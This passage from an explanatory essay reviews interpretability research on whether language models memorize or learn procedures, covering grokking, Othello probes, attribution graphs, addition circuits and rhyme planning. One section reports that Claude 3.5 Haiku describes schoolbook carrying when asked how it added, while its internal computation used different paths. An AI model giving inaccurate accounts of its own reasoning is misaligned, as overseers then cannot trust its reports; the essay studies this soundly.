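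A sequence that is missing from the training text is not proof of a general procedure either. The Austen trigram model uses only counts, yet it writes sentences that Austen never wrote. A model could also produce a new sequence without a general procedure by filling a familiar template with a new name or combining statistics about categories of words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests models on rules from invented languages. For the two rules it checks with infini-gram, counts from eight text collections did not support the correct answers. It is therefore very unlikely that the models found those answers by literal lookup, but the check does not show what they did instead.

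Even an exact match doesn't show that a model was trained on that passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first. They deleted these passages from the training text and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them. Some of the passages had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, while others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting upwards. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. So most of the 40 percent depended on similar text elsewhere in the data, which is still a kind of copying.

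How much a model memorizes depends on the data and on the training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the completion test on the open model OLMo-2-1B and found many memorized documents, especially software licences, which are widely copied on the web. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, also concludes from earlier work that exact recall usually requires repeated text. But repetition isn't always enough. The developers of the Apertus models changed the training loss to skip some tokens, which prevented the models from learning a passage as one continuous string. According to *Apertus* (2025), passages that appeared 128 times in training were no easier to extract than passages that weren't in the training data. Such a model can still write fluently, so fluent writing doesn't depend on word-for-word recall.

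### Which documents an answer depends on

Searching for matching words misses documents that taught a model something in different words. An influence estimate is meant to find these. It asks how much less probable a given answer would have become if one document had been missing from the training text. Training the model again without each document would take far too long, so researchers approximate the result:

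influence of document *x* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*)

Here ∇*f* is the direction of weight change that makes the answer more probable, and ∇*L*(*x*) is the direction that increases the loss on the document. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights opposite to ∇*L*(*x*). *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for some changes raising that loss more than others. The influence is large and positive if learning the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

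Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

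For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for computing a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents.

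If these estimates are right, the models did not answer the mathematical questions by retrieving stored answers, which counts against the no-method reading for these tasks. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents missing from the 5 million sampled from the training data. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant, and partly because the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. The study covers only three easy kinds of mathematics, which the models could already do at least 80 percent of the time, and it excludes the data used in post-training. A model that learned from worked examples may also have picked up a set of heuristics rather than the full procedure.

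*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea with an experiment in which models trained first on abstract, rule-generated data later learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

### Accuracy and the frequency of terms

According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models' accuracy at numerical reasoning correlated strongly with how often the terms appeared in the pretraining data. If a model had a fully general procedure, its accuracy should not depend on how often the particular names or numbers in a question appeared in training.

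That finding was a correlation in older models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies to see the effect. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Choosing the country mentioned more often is a reasonable heuristic, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. But it gives the wrong answer here, since Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, while France appears about three times as often in the training text they used.

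The researchers trained small models on ordinary text plus a varying number of example comparisons of countries' sizes. Early in training, the models chose the country that appeared more often in the data. Next they favoured whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question. They started to choose by size only after that, and only if comparisons made up enough of the data. At 0.01 percent the models never got past the second stage, at 0.1 percent they went through all three, and at 1 percent they skipped the second. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the first stage became much weaker and the models learned to compare sizes sooner, so the word counts were a cause of the early preference for frequent countries.

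The OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and had received no special examples, also showed stages in the same order, although not every model went through every stage on every task. Snapshots of the same model taken at different times could therefore support opposite conclusions about it.

In the small models, the preference for frequent names shrank but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the correct country was the one named more often in the training data. Ignorance about rare countries can't fully explain this, because comparing a common country with a rare one requires the same two facts whichever is larger. By then the models mostly chose by size, but name frequency still led to some wrong answers.

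## Small networks trained on tasks with known rules

Nobody knows the full rule behind ordinary web text, so it is hard to say what a correct procedure inside a large language model would look like. Some researchers instead choose a task whose rule they know, such as arithmetic or a board game. They train a small network on examples without giving it the rule, then look for the rule in its weights and activations. Shai and colleagues did this with hidden Markov models. If the task is small enough, researchers can also test every possible input, including those held back from training, which helps distinguish a general procedure from memorized answers.

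### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Their main network, a single-layer transformer, received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 38 comes after 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

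The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it had never seen, as a memorized table would. After about 10,000 of its 40,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final procedure from the weights. The network places each number on a circle. The angle of a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. If *k* is 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.2 degrees apart, so 100 is at about 319 degrees and 50 is at about 159. The network represents these positions by their cosines and sines, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

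cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This adds the two angles. In the example, the total is 478 degrees, a full turn plus 118 degrees, and 37 is at 118 degrees. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, no separate step is needed to take the remainder.

The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

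cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the right remainder gets the highest score. But if *k* is 1, 38 scores 0.998, and a tiny error could make the network output 38 instead of 37. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the total would be 5 for 37 and about −2 for 38.

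To check this account, Nanda and colleagues compared it with the network's 1.4 million scores across all questions and candidate answers. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in these scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When they deleted only the part of the activations that carries the five circles, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

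Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers without using the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually began to rely on the circles for the training questions, though its loss on new questions hardly changed. Accuracy on new questions jumped only when the network also lost its memorized answers, which had been interfering. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero during training, because the circles need smaller weights than the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never got past memorizing.

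So the claim that the network has no method fits it early in training but not at the end, even though it answers all the training questions correctly at both points. The final procedure is still not fully general, because the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and its circular representation of numbers is useful only for arithmetic modulo 113.

### Different procedures for the same task

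Networks don't always learn the same procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. An ordinary transformer added angles as described above, a procedure they call the Clock. Adding angles requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. They fixed the attention weights in a second network so that attention could not do this multiplication. The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two numbers being added.

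A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 each add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and the point halfway between the two numbers in each pair lies on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the line containing the halfway point gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza because the areas around the lines look like slices.

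The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 12 and 6 also add up to 6, but their halfway point is the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network's scores should therefore favour the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. The scores should contain an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the second network at a time. The formula with the extra factor accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for 75 percent. The network got 33 percent of the answers right with a single circle and 91 percent with three. Numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so combining the circles reduces the errors.

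Many networks used neither procedure. Among the one-layer networks that answered every held-out question correctly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in clear circles. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 percent did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. A perfect score on new questions is therefore good evidence that a network has some general method for the task, but poor evidence about which one.

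Later work looks for a common pattern. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles arise from random starting weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network that happen to start with favourable weights win out during training. If this is right, chance helps to decide which circles a network ends up with, but the trained network still uses them in the same way for every question.

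### A board inside an Othello network

Othello is closer to language than addition is, because what comes next depends on a situation that the sequence never states. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows where the players put their discs, but a disc may have changed colour many times since. Anyone working from the list normally has to keep track of the board to work out which moves are legal.

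Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network was given only the names of the squares played, such as E3, and never the board or the rules. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To test whether it was recalling games, they trained another network after excluding all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games that began with the excluded move, this network's error rate was 0.02 percent.

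Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time. The same type of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, so its low error rate depended largely on what the Othello network had learned.

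They then adjusted the network's activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one disc, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. No sequence in the training data leads to such a board, so it is hard to see how the network could have got these moves by matching sequences.

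Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so a black disc changes category with every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate.

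This also made the intervention much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the activations in each layer, after which the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors per position. Adding a different set to erase a disc left 0.02 errors per position. Because a linear probe can do very little computation, it is harder to argue that the probe worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the network, though there are other doubts about probes and interventions in general.

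The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler cue may be enough to predict them. But changing the internal board late in a game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with about 0.11 errors per position.

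### Many small rules

*othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 training programme, describes how the network works out the board using many small rules that each cover a few squares. The network can't replay the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. One of the rules applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often correct, but the rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

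Other neurons (single units in the network) detect arrangements of discs that make a move legal. For example, a move to an empty square is legal if the next square in some direction holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns, and for about 75 percent of them, at least one neuron in the later layers matched almost perfectly. Some neurons also respond to the number of moves so far, which is useful because corner squares, for instance, can't be played in the first few moves. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had learned only "a bag of independent heuristics".

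Readers of the report disagreed about whether this means the network has no algorithm. One commenter pointed out that a normal program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a computer ran them all at once. The commenter suggested that the list of rules might count as an algorithm if a short description could generate all of it. Another commenter argued that a transformer cannot use its finished boards from earlier moves to compute the current one, so it may have to rely on partial results that are only probably right.

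I think the word "heuristic" fits the rules for working out the board better than the rules for finding legal moves.

The rule about A4 is sometimes wrong, but each of the 1,036 patterns always makes its move legal. Together they are the rule of Othello written out square by square. A network that detected all of them would have a full procedure for finding legal moves on this board. But it would have learned the rule separately for each square, and could not use what it had learned to find the legal moves on a larger board.

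In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network such rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for at least 70 percent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they switched off the neurons tied to a pattern, the probability of a move fell by an average of 0.057 if that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 if a different pattern did. The move rarely disappeared completely from the network's predictions, which suggests that other mechanisms also contribute. They mention one candidate from earlier work, circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board.

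The "world model" and "bag of heuristics" accounts of this network can both be true, although people often treat them as rivals. The network represents the board, and heuristics are part of how it computes and uses that representation. A world model in this sense does not require a compact set of rules for how the world changes.

### Later Othello experiments

Several groups have repeated the experiment. The blogger alfredclwong (2025), in *othello gpt 0*, trained a network for a 6 × 6 board. It predicted legal moves 99.97 percent of the time, and linear probes again recovered the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on all 20 million random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent. After training on only 2,000 games, the models predicted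 illegal moves between 34 and 77 percent of the time, so the ability depends on a great deal of data. Models first trained on ordinary text did no better overall and often did worse.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. Even when the models were trained on all the training games, between 2.8 and 6.2 percent of their answers contained an error, far more than one would expect from the single-move results.

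To compare what the models had learned, the researchers looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's. The representations matched closely, and the researchers take this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's earlier argument that a system trained only on form cannot connect that form to anything else. The result shows that different models arrive at a similar layout of the board from move lists alone, but both sides of the mapping come from models that have seen only moves. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the moves and the rules fully determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

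Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost of the trapped discs, and in another, trapped discs disappear, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards. They trained some networks on a mixture of two games, and probes and interventions worked for each game. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. When a sequence of moves was legal in both games, altering activations in a network's middle layers could change which rules it applied.

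They also trained a network on two versions of ordinary Othello with different names for the squares. A single rotation of the activations raised the similarity between the network's representations of the two boards from 0.03 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.68 for random data. When the researchers gave the network a game that used one set of names and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the legal moves under the other set almost perfectly. So the structure of the representation depends on the board position rather than the particular tokens, which counts against the no-meaning reading for this small world.

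### Programs for a robot

Karel is a simple programming language for moving a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), trained a transformer to predict the next token in Karel programs. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training data didn't show the intermediate states. As training went on, probes could predict these states more accurately from the model's activations.

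A probe might succeed here without the network computing where the robot is. If the activations merely record the commands so far, the probe could learn what each command does and compute the robot's position itself. Jin and Rinard therefore invented new meanings for the commands, as if "turn left" now told the robot to do something else. They computed where the robot would be under these new meanings and trained new probes to read those states from the same activations. If the probes alone were interpreting the commands, they should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the network had already partly interpreted the programs.

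This control deals with a possibility that comparison with an untrained network can't rule out. Training might help a probe by improving how the network records the commands, even if the network doesn't represent the robot's position.

### Good predictions without a coherent world

Other networks predict well without a coherent model of the system that produced their data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks could give valid routes, but the street map implied by their answers was incoherent and included streets that don't exist.

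The researchers tested continuations longer than the next turn. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. A network trained on random walks through the city passed this test 100 percent of the time when only the next turn counted, but 50 percent of the time when longer continuations counted as well. Predicting the next turn correctly is a weak test of whether a network has a map, because many corners allow the same turns.

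Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to two networks from Li and colleagues' original Othello study. The network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on about 140,000 games by strong players did not. In another test, the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal moves. The first network still produced nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately. The second network had far fewer games to learn from, and strong players reach only some of the possible positions, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

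The comparison also shows that a probe can recover most of a board from a network that doesn't keep track of the game reliably. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe read about 91 percent of the squares correctly in the network trained on expert games.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also examines a network trained on planetary orbits. Under Newton's laws, the motion of planets depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had learned these laws, its answers to new but related questions should depend on those quantities too. When the researchers adapted the network to such questions, its answers showed only a weak tendency to do so, which fits its nonsensical law of gravitation.

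More data does not seem to be enough to fix this. According to a follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure occurred even in a transformer about the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. The paper distinguishes Kepler's description of the shapes of the planets' paths, which is enough to predict where a planet will go next, from Newton's explanation of why it moves that way. It argues that inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network's design and training, influence which kind of world model a transformer learns.

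The orbit results don't support the no-method reading, because fitting a curve to a planet's path is a method even if it involves no forces. The taxi results are closer to what Bender and colleagues described. A network that gives good directions from an impossible map may have many heuristics that work on familiar routes but aren't consistent with any single street layout.

### The limits of a clean task

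All of these networks learned under easier conditions than a chatbot does. The Othello network was trained on 20 million games without a single illegal move, and had nothing else to predict. Keeping track of the board improved its predictions on almost every move. Even so, the network trained on expert games did not learn to do this reliably. According to the 2024 report on heuristics, the Othello network may also be much too large for its task, which would give it room for many separate rules that a network with more to learn could not fit.

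Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about modular addition. Their network solved one simple task with one circuit, and even that took a lot of work by hand to understand. Large models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The small network also went through the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, while a large language model learns to add from text that is mostly about other things and includes some wrong sums. The mixed Othello networks are a small step towards such conditions, but they handled only two games at a time, both played on the same board.

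These experiments refute the general argument that a network trained only to predict sequences can do no more than recombine the sequences it has seen. They don't show which methods, if any, a large model has learned from ordinary text.

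## Mechanisms found inside large language models

A large language model is harder to interpret than an Othello network. It has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, some researchers first translate the activations into more readable units, while others study a narrow task, such as adding two numbers, where they know what to look for.

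### How an attribution graph is made

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the first route. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

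The researchers first built a more readable stand-in for part of the model. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. The stand-in is a second network, trained to predict the output of these blocks from their input. Its units are called features, and almost all of them are inactive on any given token. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Many respond to a single recognizable thing, such as Texas, and the researchers labelled each one by reading the passages that activate it most.

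The stand-in does not reproduce the original model's output exactly. Researchers who study a single prompt therefore add back the difference, as Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in its replication of the method. These corrections appear in the graph, but nobody can interpret them. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

Next, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final output. They drop weak links and group by hand the features with related meanings, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.

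Everything so far describes the stand-in and is only a hypothesis about Claude. In the last step, the researchers test that hypothesis by turning a group of features down or up in Claude and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They acknowledge that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They call their examples existence proofs, which seems right, since one clear case of a general procedure is enough to show that a model doesn't always join pieces case by case. But these examples can't show how often a model works this way, because the prompts that produce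 readable graphs may be the ones that the model handles in an orderly way. The other three quarters could involve equally orderly procedures that the method misses, for instance in attention, or something much messier.

According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and two other organizations have since collaborated to replicate and extend this research.

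### From a city to its state to its capital

One of the simplest graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

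When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second half of the computation therefore works for more than one state, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model stitches text together haphazardly. The circuit does have limits, since replacements that involved places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention.

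The same researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated many of the same features. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. Adding features for "hot", also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language.

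These results are relevant to the no-meaning reading because the three prompts share a meaning but no words, and the answer depends on parts of the model that respond to all three. However, the question is very easy, and the edit required making the synonym features six times as strong as normal. Bender and colleagues could also reply that training text includes translations and dictionaries, so a model could learn which words correspond without learning what any of them refer to.

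### Three accounts of addition

Large models can add small numbers without writing out any steps. Three groups of researchers have looked for the method, and each describes it differently.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one part of a model at a time with those from a different calculation and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, they found a circuit that accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the blocks of neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer in those blocks, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the calculations right.

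Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of these neurons as heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. No single heuristic is precise enough to give the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one heuristic raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, is raised by all three.

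Their standard for calling a neuron a heuristic was fairly loose, since the calculations that activated the neuron most only had to overlap by more than 60 percent with those the rule covers. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. The number of possible sums supports the claim that the answers aren't memorized. There are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with answers up to 1,000, and the addition circuit relies on about 3,200 neurons, so it can't devote a neuron to each sum.

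*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that models store numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase gives its size, and its position around the turn gives its remainder when divided by the number of steps in a full turn. If a full turn takes ten steps, for instance, the numbers 36, 46 and 56 are directly above one another, and the angle corresponds to the last digit.

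On this account, models add with the Clock, a procedure for adding angles that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. Attention brings information about both numbers to the last token. In the main model, neurons in layers 14 to 18 then turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter formula for the *a* + *b* helix fitted the last token's activations better than a standard 27-dimensional statistical summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same helix in all three models they examined and consider this compelling evidence for the Clock.

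The third account comes from the attribution graphs, in which Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Although the estimate is off by three, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

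Children learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described this method. But their graph of how the model had produced 95 in that conversation showed the same two paths. They think the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. If so, the parrot metaphor describes the model's explanation much better than its addition.

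The last-digit feature is also active outside ordinary sums. In a list of references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 supplies the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Reuse of the same feature across such different contexts would be unexpected in a model that only joined familiar phrases.

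These accounts overlap. The rule for results between 150 and 180 does the same kind of job as the feature for sums near 92, and Lindsey and colleagues also call the steps of their two paths heuristics. The helix instead describes how numbers are laid out in the activations. A neuron that responds to a range of heights on the helix would look like a rule about a range of numbers, and one that responds to an angle would look like a rule about last digits. A model could therefore use the heuristics to read and write positions on a helix. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier work found repeating number patterns of this kind in a model, but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

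The accounts do conflict over how the model combines two numbers. The Clock combines the angles of any two numbers with the same formula. In the Anthropic account, the model looks up memorized sums of single digits. In the account by Nikankin and colleagues, many independent heuristics each contribute a little to the answer. Finding a helix for *a* + *b* doesn't settle this, because a model that looked up the last digit and estimated the size could store its answer on the same helix. The small networks that Zhong and colleagues studied also placed numbers on circles but combined them in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues tested their own account more directly by switching off the neurons for one heuristic at a time and comparing the effect on calculations it covers with the effect on others. They conclude that the combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy.

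None of the three groups found the schoolbook method of addition, which works for numbers of any length. Lindsey and colleagues examined two-digit numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues used numbers small enough that the model represents each as a single token. Within that range, estimating the sum and looking up its last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. This method is far from haphazard, though it is well short of a general procedure for addition.

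### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can use rhyming couplets to test whether a model prepares for words it hasn't reached yet. The model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose a rhyme first and write towards it. Researchers call the second behaviour planning, by which they mean only that a representation of a later word influences the words before it.

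Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features later helped produce both the word "rabbit" and the comparison leading up to it, "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead, with no comparison. Interventions on these features changed the final word only when made at the line break.

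They then took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line. In 70 percent of cases, the model ended the next line with the corresponding word. One poem began with a silver moon and its gentle light, and the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" features, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With the "rabbit" features, it wrote that the moon lit the path of a lone white rabbit. Both new lines were grammatical and ended in a word that the poem gave the model no reason to use. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the model was not repeating a couplet it had seen.

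The study's 70 percent figure is the success rate of an artificial insertion. In about half of the poems, the researchers found planned words that the model had chosen itself. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the stand-in may lack features for the words the model planned.

This result removes one common argument for the parrot description, that a system producing one token at a time can't take later words into account. The probability of "like" can depend on a rhyme several words away. Training also rewards this kind of preparation, as in the small networks of Shai and colleagues, which kept information that would not matter until a few tokens later.

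### Planning in other models

Claude is proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce the rhyme result. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for "sick", and took the difference between the two averages, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at a single token should switch the rhyme from one family to the other.

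In most models, steering towards a different rhyme made the second line end in that rhyme about as reliably as the models rhymed without any intervention. For example, after a first line ending in "reddish brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering towards "rain" and "pain", the line ended in "sun and rain" instead.

A change of rhyme doesn't show that the model planned the line around it. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the last word and having the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should often produce a word from the same rhyme family even without the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. After steering, they produced the new rhyme at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that this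 kind of planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They count something as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to produce both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. Their simplest test uses a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" first.

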